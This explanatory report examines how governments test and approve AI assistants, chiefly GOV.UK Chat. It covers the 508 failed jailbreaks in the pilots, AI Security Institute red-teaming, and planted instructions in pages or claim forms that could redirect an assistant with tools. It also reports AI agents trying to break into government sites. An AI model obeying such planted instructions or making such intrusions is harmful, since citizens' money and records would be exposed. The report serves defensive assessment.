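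The AI research laboratory Transluce found that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a civil rights data system at the US Department of Education and the website of Library and Archives Canada. The methods matched earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but it would not "confidently attribute" these attempts to the company (The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*). CNews' *ChatGPT атаковал правительственные сайты США, Канады и Австралии* (2026) reports that Transluce also connected the attempts with aggressive requests to the websites of the White House, the Pentagon and several American states.

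An agency that sees an automated intruder now has at least three kinds of suspect, one of which has no hostile purpose. Officials may accuse a foreign government of something that a badly supervised agent did, or they may blame a runaway agent for a real spying operation. A state unit could encourage the second mistake by copying such an agent's behaviour.

Politics further delays attribution. Hackers broke into Britain's Foreign Office in October 2025, but the government confirmed it only in December, after The Sun blamed a China-based group. The trade minister said it was "not clear" who was responsible. When officials do name a country, their confidence usually grows over weeks. In the CIA case, early signs pointed to China, and by December officials thought China was most likely responsible, partly because of evidence that is not public. The security firm SpyCloud gave the New York Times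 research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such servers are a better clue than Artex to who is responsible, because an attacker chooses and pays for them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The clearest proof of such an attack would be a government investigation report that showed the attacker got in through an assistant or its credentials, and explained why a state was to blame. Investigators would need logs that few agencies keep, showing every passage the assistant retrieved, where each came from, every tool it called and whose access rights it used. Without these logs, a hidden instruction that worked would look like an ordinary request from an official.

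Model suppliers may see the first signs of such attacks, because state groups that use commercial models to plan them leave records on the supplier's servers. Anthropic's 2025 account came from such records. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google reported that a state group had used its models to write hidden instructions for a particular government's assistant, that would show intent even if every attempt failed. Groups that run open-weight models on their own machines would leave no records with a supplier.

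Agencies could also plant honeytokens, as the NCSC recommends. These are false credentials or records placed where no legitimate user would go, so that any use of one raises an alarm. If the tax agency created a fictitious firm that only the assistant's lookup tool could find, a query for that firm would show that somebody was misusing the assistant. The log might lead back to the document that prompted the query, but it would not show who wrote the document.

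Ukraine may be the first country to show whether state cyber units would attack these assistants. It added an AI assistant, Diia.AI, to its government services portal in September 2025, and Russia has the skill and motive to attack it. A sustained Russian effort against Diia.AI would confirm that state units consider such assistants worth the effort. If Ukrainian defenders looked carefully and found that Russia kept attacking the registers behind it instead, that would support the view that ordinary targets are easier.

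Evidence that states are not interested in attacking these assistants would take longer to gather. Assistants with access to personal records would have to run under close monitoring for several years, and agencies would have to report all break-ins, including embarrassing ones. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours. Ministers have so far promised only to review whether the rules should cover the government's own services (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)).

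## What testing and approval before launch can show

Officials must decide whether a new assistant is safe enough to launch without waiting the several years it could take to learn whether state cyber units want to attack it. They base the decision on the reviews, break-in tests and small trials done so far. Security specialists call this evidence "assurance", a term that also covers what an operator learns after launch. Governments require very different amounts of it. Britain's GOV.UK Chat has one of the fullest public records of such evidence.

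### How GDS checked GOV.UK Chat

In November 2024, just before the first public pilot, GDS admitted that its own staff had got the chatbot to produce harmful or inappropriate replies during internal testing. The team strengthened the filters, took advice from specialists elsewhere in government and went ahead with the pilot, telling the public that jailbreaks were still possible.

The formal checks came later, and GDS lists three in its public record, all completed in September 2025 before it tried the chatbot in the GOV.UK app. The first was a data protection impact assessment, which examines what personal data a service handles and how using it could harm people. British law requires one for high-risk uses of personal data, and an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data regulator before it starts using the data.

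The second was a review under Secure by Design, the government's framework for building security into a service from the start. Project teams largely assess themselves, recording who is responsible for each risk and whether the protections are adequate.

The third was an IT health check, in which specialists try to break into a system. For GOV.UK Chat, the testers also tried to jailbreak the chatbot. This check comes closest of the three to what a thief would do, because a thief may well ignore the chat box and attack a server or an administrator's account.

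GDS also arranged red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, did some of this work, as did the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit that builds AI tools. According to GDS, the institute and the health check's testers both found the chatbot resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. In the record, GDS does not give the number of attacks, the hours the testers spent or the weaknesses they found.

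The institute publishes unwelcome findings about other organisations' systems, so there is little reason to suspect that it was lenient with this one. But the institute and GDS both belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the same ministers were responsible for the testers and for the service awaiting launch.

The two pilots of GOV.UK Chat mainly tested whether the chatbot helped people. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, the Government Digital Service (GDS) gave 641 people a test copy of the phone app for four weeks, and they asked 2,670 questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS rates an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part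 of the question.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses that GDS analysed, so a few less favourable responses would have changed them noticeably. The accuracy figure rests on many more answers. Since one answer in ten already falls short, a false line that an attacker got into the chatbot's replies could be mistaken for an ordinary error.

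GDS then released the chatbot to everyone with the app, without publicity, on 26 March 2026. This gave GDS seven weeks to check that the safeguards worked in ordinary use before it invited more people. GDS reported that performance matched the second pilot, but did not say how many jailbreak attempts there were in those weeks. At the pilots' rate, the 15,000 questions would have included nearly 290 attempts.

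Monitoring continues now that the service is public. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated checks that flag possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. A filter also blocks unsuitable questions before the model drafts anything. In the same article, the agency acknowledges that no application of this kind is "completely foolproof".

Outsiders can learn from the public record which checks took place and when, but very little about the results. They can also try the chatbot themselves. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes how the consumer group asked it common tax questions after launch. When asked whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot said they don't. This is correct, because tax starts with the next penny, but Which? thought the answer could mislead someone. Outsiders can find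 confusing answers this way, but they can't examine the logs, credentials or administrators' accounts.

### What 508 failed jailbreaks prove

People tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat 508 times during the two pilots, about once in every 52 questions, and GDS says its safeguards prevented every attempt.

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 508 fail is (1 − *p*)^508. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.59% and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 0.59% the 95% upper bound on *p*. Dividing three by the number of failures gives nearly the same bound.

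At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 500 new attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^500, or about 95%. So the pilots can't rule out that an attacker with a few hundred tries would almost certainly succeed against the chatbot.

The true rate may be much lower. But a chatbot that gave way once in 1,000 attempts would have had about a 60% chance of getting through both pilots without giving way, and someone who made 3,000 attempts against it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, GDS would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. To show that it is below one in 10,000, GDS would need about 30,000, which is more than all the questions people asked in both pilots.

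The assumptions make the result look stronger than it is. GDS changed the chatbot significantly between the pilots. The first pilot began in November 2024. GDS named Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the second, and the date in that model's identifier is six months later. About 90% of the questions came in the first pilot. If the jailbreak attempts were spread in the same way, only about 51 of them tested the app version used in the second pilot, and 51 failed attempts give an upper bound of 5.7% on the success rate.

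The attempts were probably not independent either. Someone who fails with one trick tends to try a variation of it, so 20 attempts by one person are weaker evidence than one attempt each by 20 people. GDS doesn't say how many people made the 508 attempts.

GDS also hasn't explained how it counted jailbreak attempts. If it used software, the count would include only the attempts the software recognised. A jailbreak that got past the filters might have looked like an ordinary question and not been counted. People might have caught it afterwards, but GDS scored or reviewed only about 2,400 answers, roughly 9% of the total. The "508 out of 508" figure therefore covers only the attacks GDS noticed, though this doesn't show that any attempt succeeded.

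### Pilot users and professional attackers

Most people who tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat were probably curious or bored. They had little to gain, and most would have given up after a few attempts. Staff in a state cyber unit are paid to attack a specific target, and they can automate their attempts.

News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute asking a commercial chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. It refused, but eventually complied after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The institute has found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, for earlier models and several hours for later ones. That is progress, but several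 hours is still a short time for a government hacker.

Professional attackers can also practise out of GDS's sight. GDS has named its model supplier and search software and described the order of the system's steps, and the guidance is public. A state unit could build a rough copy, attack it thousands of times and use only its best attempts on the real service. Some attacks that worked on the copy would fail, because the unit would have to guess GDS's hidden instructions and filters. But GDS might see only three attempts and conclude that no serious attacker was trying.

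IBTimes UK reported that AI agents have made persistent attacks fast and cheap. A low chance of success per attempt protects a system only while each attempt takes time or money.

The pilots also tested only one route of attack. Pilot users couldn't edit GOV.UK pages, so their 508 failures don't show what would happen if an intruder planted an instruction in one. GDS could test this by adding a page with a planted instruction to a private copy of the search index, and the institute may have run a similar test.

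### Why the result does not carry over to an assistant that acts

A successful jailbreak of GOV.UK Chat does little harm. The attacker sees an embarrassing reply on their own phone and perhaps sends a screenshot to a newspaper. Even if the true jailbreak rate were as high as 0.59%, GDS could reasonably launch.

If an assistant could change the bank account into which a benefit is paid, and criminals planted instructions in 10,000 claim forms, about 59 of those attacks would work at a success rate of 0.59%. The model would be no more vulnerable than before, but each successful attack would now divert money that someone may need for rent.

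GOV.UK Chat's final filter checks a finished answer before the user sees it. An assistant with tools acts before it answers, so a filter in that position would approve a message about a payment that had already gone through. Such an assistant needs other defences at the point of action, and the 508 blocked conversations don't show how well those would work.

A change to an assistant can invalidate earlier test results even if it adds no new powers. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the app pilot, and GDS is considering showing users the first words before the model has finished. GDS says this would mean redesigning some of the safeguards, presumably because the filter currently checks the whole draft before anyone reads it.

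Britain will soon need evidence about assistants that do more. GDS is experimenting with agents that complete tasks for users, and wants to transfer people to a department's support staff within the same chat. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a separate assistant, built with Anthropic, that would start by helping people find work. It is part of a plan to use agents for national government services, with a pilot expected in 2026. GOV.UK Chat's record is a fair guide to an agent that only suggests vacancies, but once the agent can submit an application or report to a benefits office, its builders will have to redo most of the testing.

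### American checks before launch

The United States has a more formal system, but it mainly examines suppliers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for government use. It is moving to a faster process called 20x, which measures a service's security against "Key Security Indicators" instead of using a written description. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the search company Perplexity was the first to reach Class C under the complete new rules. Class C corresponds roughly to the old "moderate" level.

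Independent assessors must check a service against the hundreds of rules that apply to it. FedRAMP expects them to report what they examined and the evidence for each result, and to be independent enough of the supplier to challenge its claims. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* explains that in the pilot phase, FedRAMP's director signed each authorisation and officials at other agencies could reuse it. Reuse saves each agency from repeating the work, but it also passes any mistake on to many agencies.

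The classes reflect the scope and depth of the material that a supplier provides for assessment, according to *FedRAMP compliance 2026*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult. A higher class therefore doesn't mean a safer product. FedRAMP (2026) describes the classes as a way for suppliers to increase their investment and assurance as agencies become more interested. A new supplier can therefore start with a light check, and some products may spread faster than their assurance grows. FedRAMP says that agencies already widely use products that earned limited pilot certificates before the 2026 rules came out, though it lacks the data to show this.

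GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI for federal workers if the supplier could meet the pilot requirements within two months of qualifying. By November 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certificate, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certificate, and Anthropic had begun the process. These certificates would cover part of America.gov only if the site uses the certified version of a product. Even then, they don't cover what the National Design Studio has built around the models.

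Perplexity's certificate lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use a product that searches the live web. Meeting FedRAMP's rules can show that Perplexity protects its servers and staff accounts, but the product still reads pages written by strangers, any of which could contain a hidden instruction. An agency that connected the product to internal files would need to test that connection separately.

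The Office of Management and Budget's rules on AI come closer to covering the assistant itself. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and stop using it if it fell short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. America.gov's present question box hardly qualifies. The passport service might not qualify either, because the definition depends on a system's influence on decisions rather than on what an attacker could reach through it. State Department officials will make the passport decisions, yet an attack on the service could expose applicants' files.

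The order that established America.gov requires agencies to connect their services in a "secure and privacy-preserving manner", according to Biometric Update, and any AI used with the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent", according to National Law Review. No one can test whether a service meets these requirements until someone decides how to measure them. OMB could do so in the instructions it must issue by 28 December.

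The first transaction, online passport applications, is due to start in December, possibly before the instructions appear. Under the separate Login.gov memorandum, agencies have 240 days to assess the identity risks of their public services, according to MeriTalk, so their deadline is 28 April 2027. The State Department may finish its assessment before people start applying, but the deadlines don't require it to.

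President Trump also set up a review of the most advanced models by executive order in June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find software flaws. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that developers may give the government access 30 days before they release such a model to others. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars officials from using the review to make clearance mandatory. The review measures how well a model can attack. A model that does very well on this measure can still be mediocre at resisting attacks, which is the ability a government assistant's operator needs to know about.

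### Other countries' checks

South Korea's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, reviews the security of public bodies' systems, and it cleared the network behind the shared staff platform. It has been replacing a strict separation of government networks with a framework that grades information as classified, sensitive or open and sets controls to match. Because the agency studies hostile hackers, it is well placed to anticipate what they would do. But its findings are mostly secret, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment that a cleared system is safe.

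Japan assesses cloud services separately from how ministries use AI. Under its Information System Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), registered auditors check cloud services against a common list of controls, and the government publishes the services that pass. In principle, ministries should buy from that list. The Digital Agency's 2025 guideline on generative AI covers how ministries use the technology. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer and sorts its projects by risk, and an expert advisory board considers the riskier ones. The Digital Agency also runs Gennai, the largest system its guideline covers.

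Singapore's Government Technology Agency offers two tools to teams that build assistants. Litmus runs a set of safety and security tests on an AI application, and Sentinel is a collection of filters that teams can add. Litmus gives small agencies tests they could not have written themselves. But every agency gets the same tests, and developers who run a fixed set often enough learn to pass it.

Estonia gives AI tools, including Bürokratt, traffic-light ratings. Officials can understand a colour more quickly than a FedRAMP assessment. But a tool's risk depends on what people connect to it. A version of Bürokratt that explains opening hours and one that takes payments would need separate ratings, and the same version might need different ratings in different agencies.

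| Regime | What it checks | Who checks | What the public can see | Whether a failure can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat's checks | Personal data, IT security, jailbreaks, answer quality | GDS, specialist testers, AI Security Institute | Names and dates of checks; pilot totals | GDS decides; the data regulator can step in over personal data |
| FedRAMP (US) | Security of a cloud service | Independent assessors, then FedRAMP | Certified services and their class | It can block the service, though each agency makes its own decision to use one |
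| OMB's AI rules (US) | High-impact uses of AI | The agency using the AI | Lists of uses and summaries of waivers | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| America.gov order (US) | General aims for security, privacy and accuracy | GSA, OMB and the agencies | The order itself | Only if OMB sets a standard |
| Intelligence service review (South Korea) | Public bodies' networks and systems | National Intelligence Service | Sometimes the outcome, rarely the findings | Yes |
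| ISMAP (Japan) | Cloud services | Registered auditors | List of approved services | Ministries should not normally buy an unlisted service |
| AI guideline (Japan) | Ministries' uses of generative AI | Each ministry, with an advisory board for risky uses | The guideline | The ministry decides |
| Litmus (Singapore) | An AI application's response to test attacks | The agency's own team | Little about individual applications | The agency decides |

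Almost all these regimes examine one product or one agency's project at a time, so they could approve every agency's chatbot and still miss a dangerous route between two of them.

### Proposals for agents and connected systems

Suppose 20 agencies share an assistant, and each has one source of text from outsiders, such as a complaints inbox, and one tool that can change a record. A hidden instruction could enter through any of the 20 sources and trigger any of the 20 tools, so there are 400 possible routes, and 380 of them cross from one agency to another. A 21st agency would add 41 routes, and testing the new agency by itself would cover only one of them.

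Approving each connection separately would let officials check its particular risks. Before the tax agency let a grants office's assistant look up firms, for example, its officials would ask what outside text the assistant reads, whose access rights it uses and how to cut it off. Testers can't keep trying every combination of 400 routes, so approval would work best where software blocks most of them. Separate approvals also cause delay. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, says security reviews, among other things, complicate the use of agents in government. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that staff at her health agency can use AI in a browser to compare documents but don't have agents.

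Gleason also asked how people could limit what an agent may do for them, withdraw its access and keep track of the tools they had authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on these problems. Early in 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, asked the public how to secure them, and proposed work on agents' identities and permissions. It is also adapting its catalogue of federal security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Such standards could give FedRAMP's assessors something specific to check in an agent, but they take years to write, and America.gov's first transactions are due this month.

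In 2025 the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems, building on a British code of practice. Their 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. One provision calls for developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The requirements are voluntary unless a government writes them into its contracts, and they are too general to determine whether a tax agency should accept requests from another agency's chatbot.

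Each new model has to be tested from scratch, because results from the old model don't count for the new one. Supporting a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeeds takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Automated attacks make this much testing practical, and GDS, whose system lets it adopt new models as they appear, already uses automated evaluation to compare versions. A sensible rule would let a new model answer questions after a day of automated tests, but not use tools until human testers had attacked it too.

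The operator also has to know that the service has changed. Some of America.gov's answers changed on its first day, and TechRadar's reviewer objected that such changes should not happen invisibly. An approval given that morning would have applied to a slightly different service from the one running that evening. FedScoop has published a call for agencies to routinely record every automated step, so that they can produce the record later without having to reconstruct it. With those records, testers could run last month's conversations through a new version and see where its answers differ.

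A government's testers may also lose access to models. For a time, the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by October 2026 the AI Security Institute had resumed that work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During the interruption, GDS could still have run test attacks on its own chatbot, because the model runs in its account. But the institute would not have had early access to an American model that GDS might adopt next.

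A written safety case would bring the evidence together in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step and a list of assumptions. British offshore oil platforms have needed one since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster. For passports on America.gov, the main claim might be that nobody can open another applicant's file through the assistant. The supporting claim would be that the State Department's server accepts only a token for the signed-in applicant, and the evidence would be thousands of refused requests for other people's files. The argument would hold even if hidden instructions fooled the model, but it would assume that Login.gov's signing key is secret. If somebody stole the key, the case would lapse until the operators dealt with the theft.

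Safety cases can be badly wrong when the people who write them want a particular answer. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case contained many errors and that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assistant's safety case therefore needs a hostile reviewer from outside the project who has time to read it and the authority to reject it.

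Outsiders can help after launch if they have somewhere to report what they find. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC explore how far the methods for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. Applying them to AI is difficult because programmers can usually repair a software flaw, while a jailbreak may be one example of a weakness that different wording can still exploit.

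Joint drills would test how staff at the agencies and the supplier respond to an attack. In one useful drill, they would pretend that a thief has the assistant's token for the tax agency and time how long it takes them to cancel it. Australia's minister heard about the OpenAI intrusion days late, a problem that a drill would probably have exposed quickly.

Britain's AI minister announced in October that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the department for culture and digital affairs would work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the wider package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also said that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, the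 operators of essential services. For a shared assistant, that would leave out the AI developer, which is the party most likely to notice that a state group had misused its model.

### A launch gate or a continuous process

Ireland's NCSC-IE regards AI security as a continuous process, and most of the evidence about testing supports this view. A government assistant changes whenever an official edits a page, the supplier replaces the model or an agency adds a tool, and attackers also learn new methods. A certificate issued in September therefore covers only the system as it was then and the attacks known at the time. The former security chief who wrote in FedScoop makes a similar point about identity checks, saying that an agency is "measuring the wrong thing" if the only figure it can produce is the date of its permission to operate.

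A continuous process has no set point at which a system must pass, and NCSC-IE's own survey found little monitoring of AI systems. Busy agencies postpone work that has no deadline, but project teams take a launch date seriously. Before launch, a checker can withhold approval. After launch, the public is using the service and the old phone line may have lost its staff, so a checker who finds a serious fault has to argue for withdrawing a service that people rely on.

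Monitoring also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. The Drift intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes. An agency watching its logs carefully might have learned of such a theft the same day but could not have got the records back.

Approval before launch matters more when a tool's mistakes are hard to reverse. GDS could open a read-only chatbot quietly, watch it for seven weeks and correct mistakes as they appeared, because hardly any of them would be irreversible. The same approach would be reckless for a tool that releases medical records or redirects pensions. For such a tool, it makes sense to require approval for each new power and each new connection, from a named official who can refuse. Approval should also expire when the model or the connection changes, so that checks continue after launch.

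After the attack on DWP, Prime Minister Burnham asked the cabinet secretary for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across departments. The review covers services that millions of people already use, which makes it harder than checking them before launch. If it finds a serious weakness in one, officials will have to either leave that service exposed while they repair it or switch it off.
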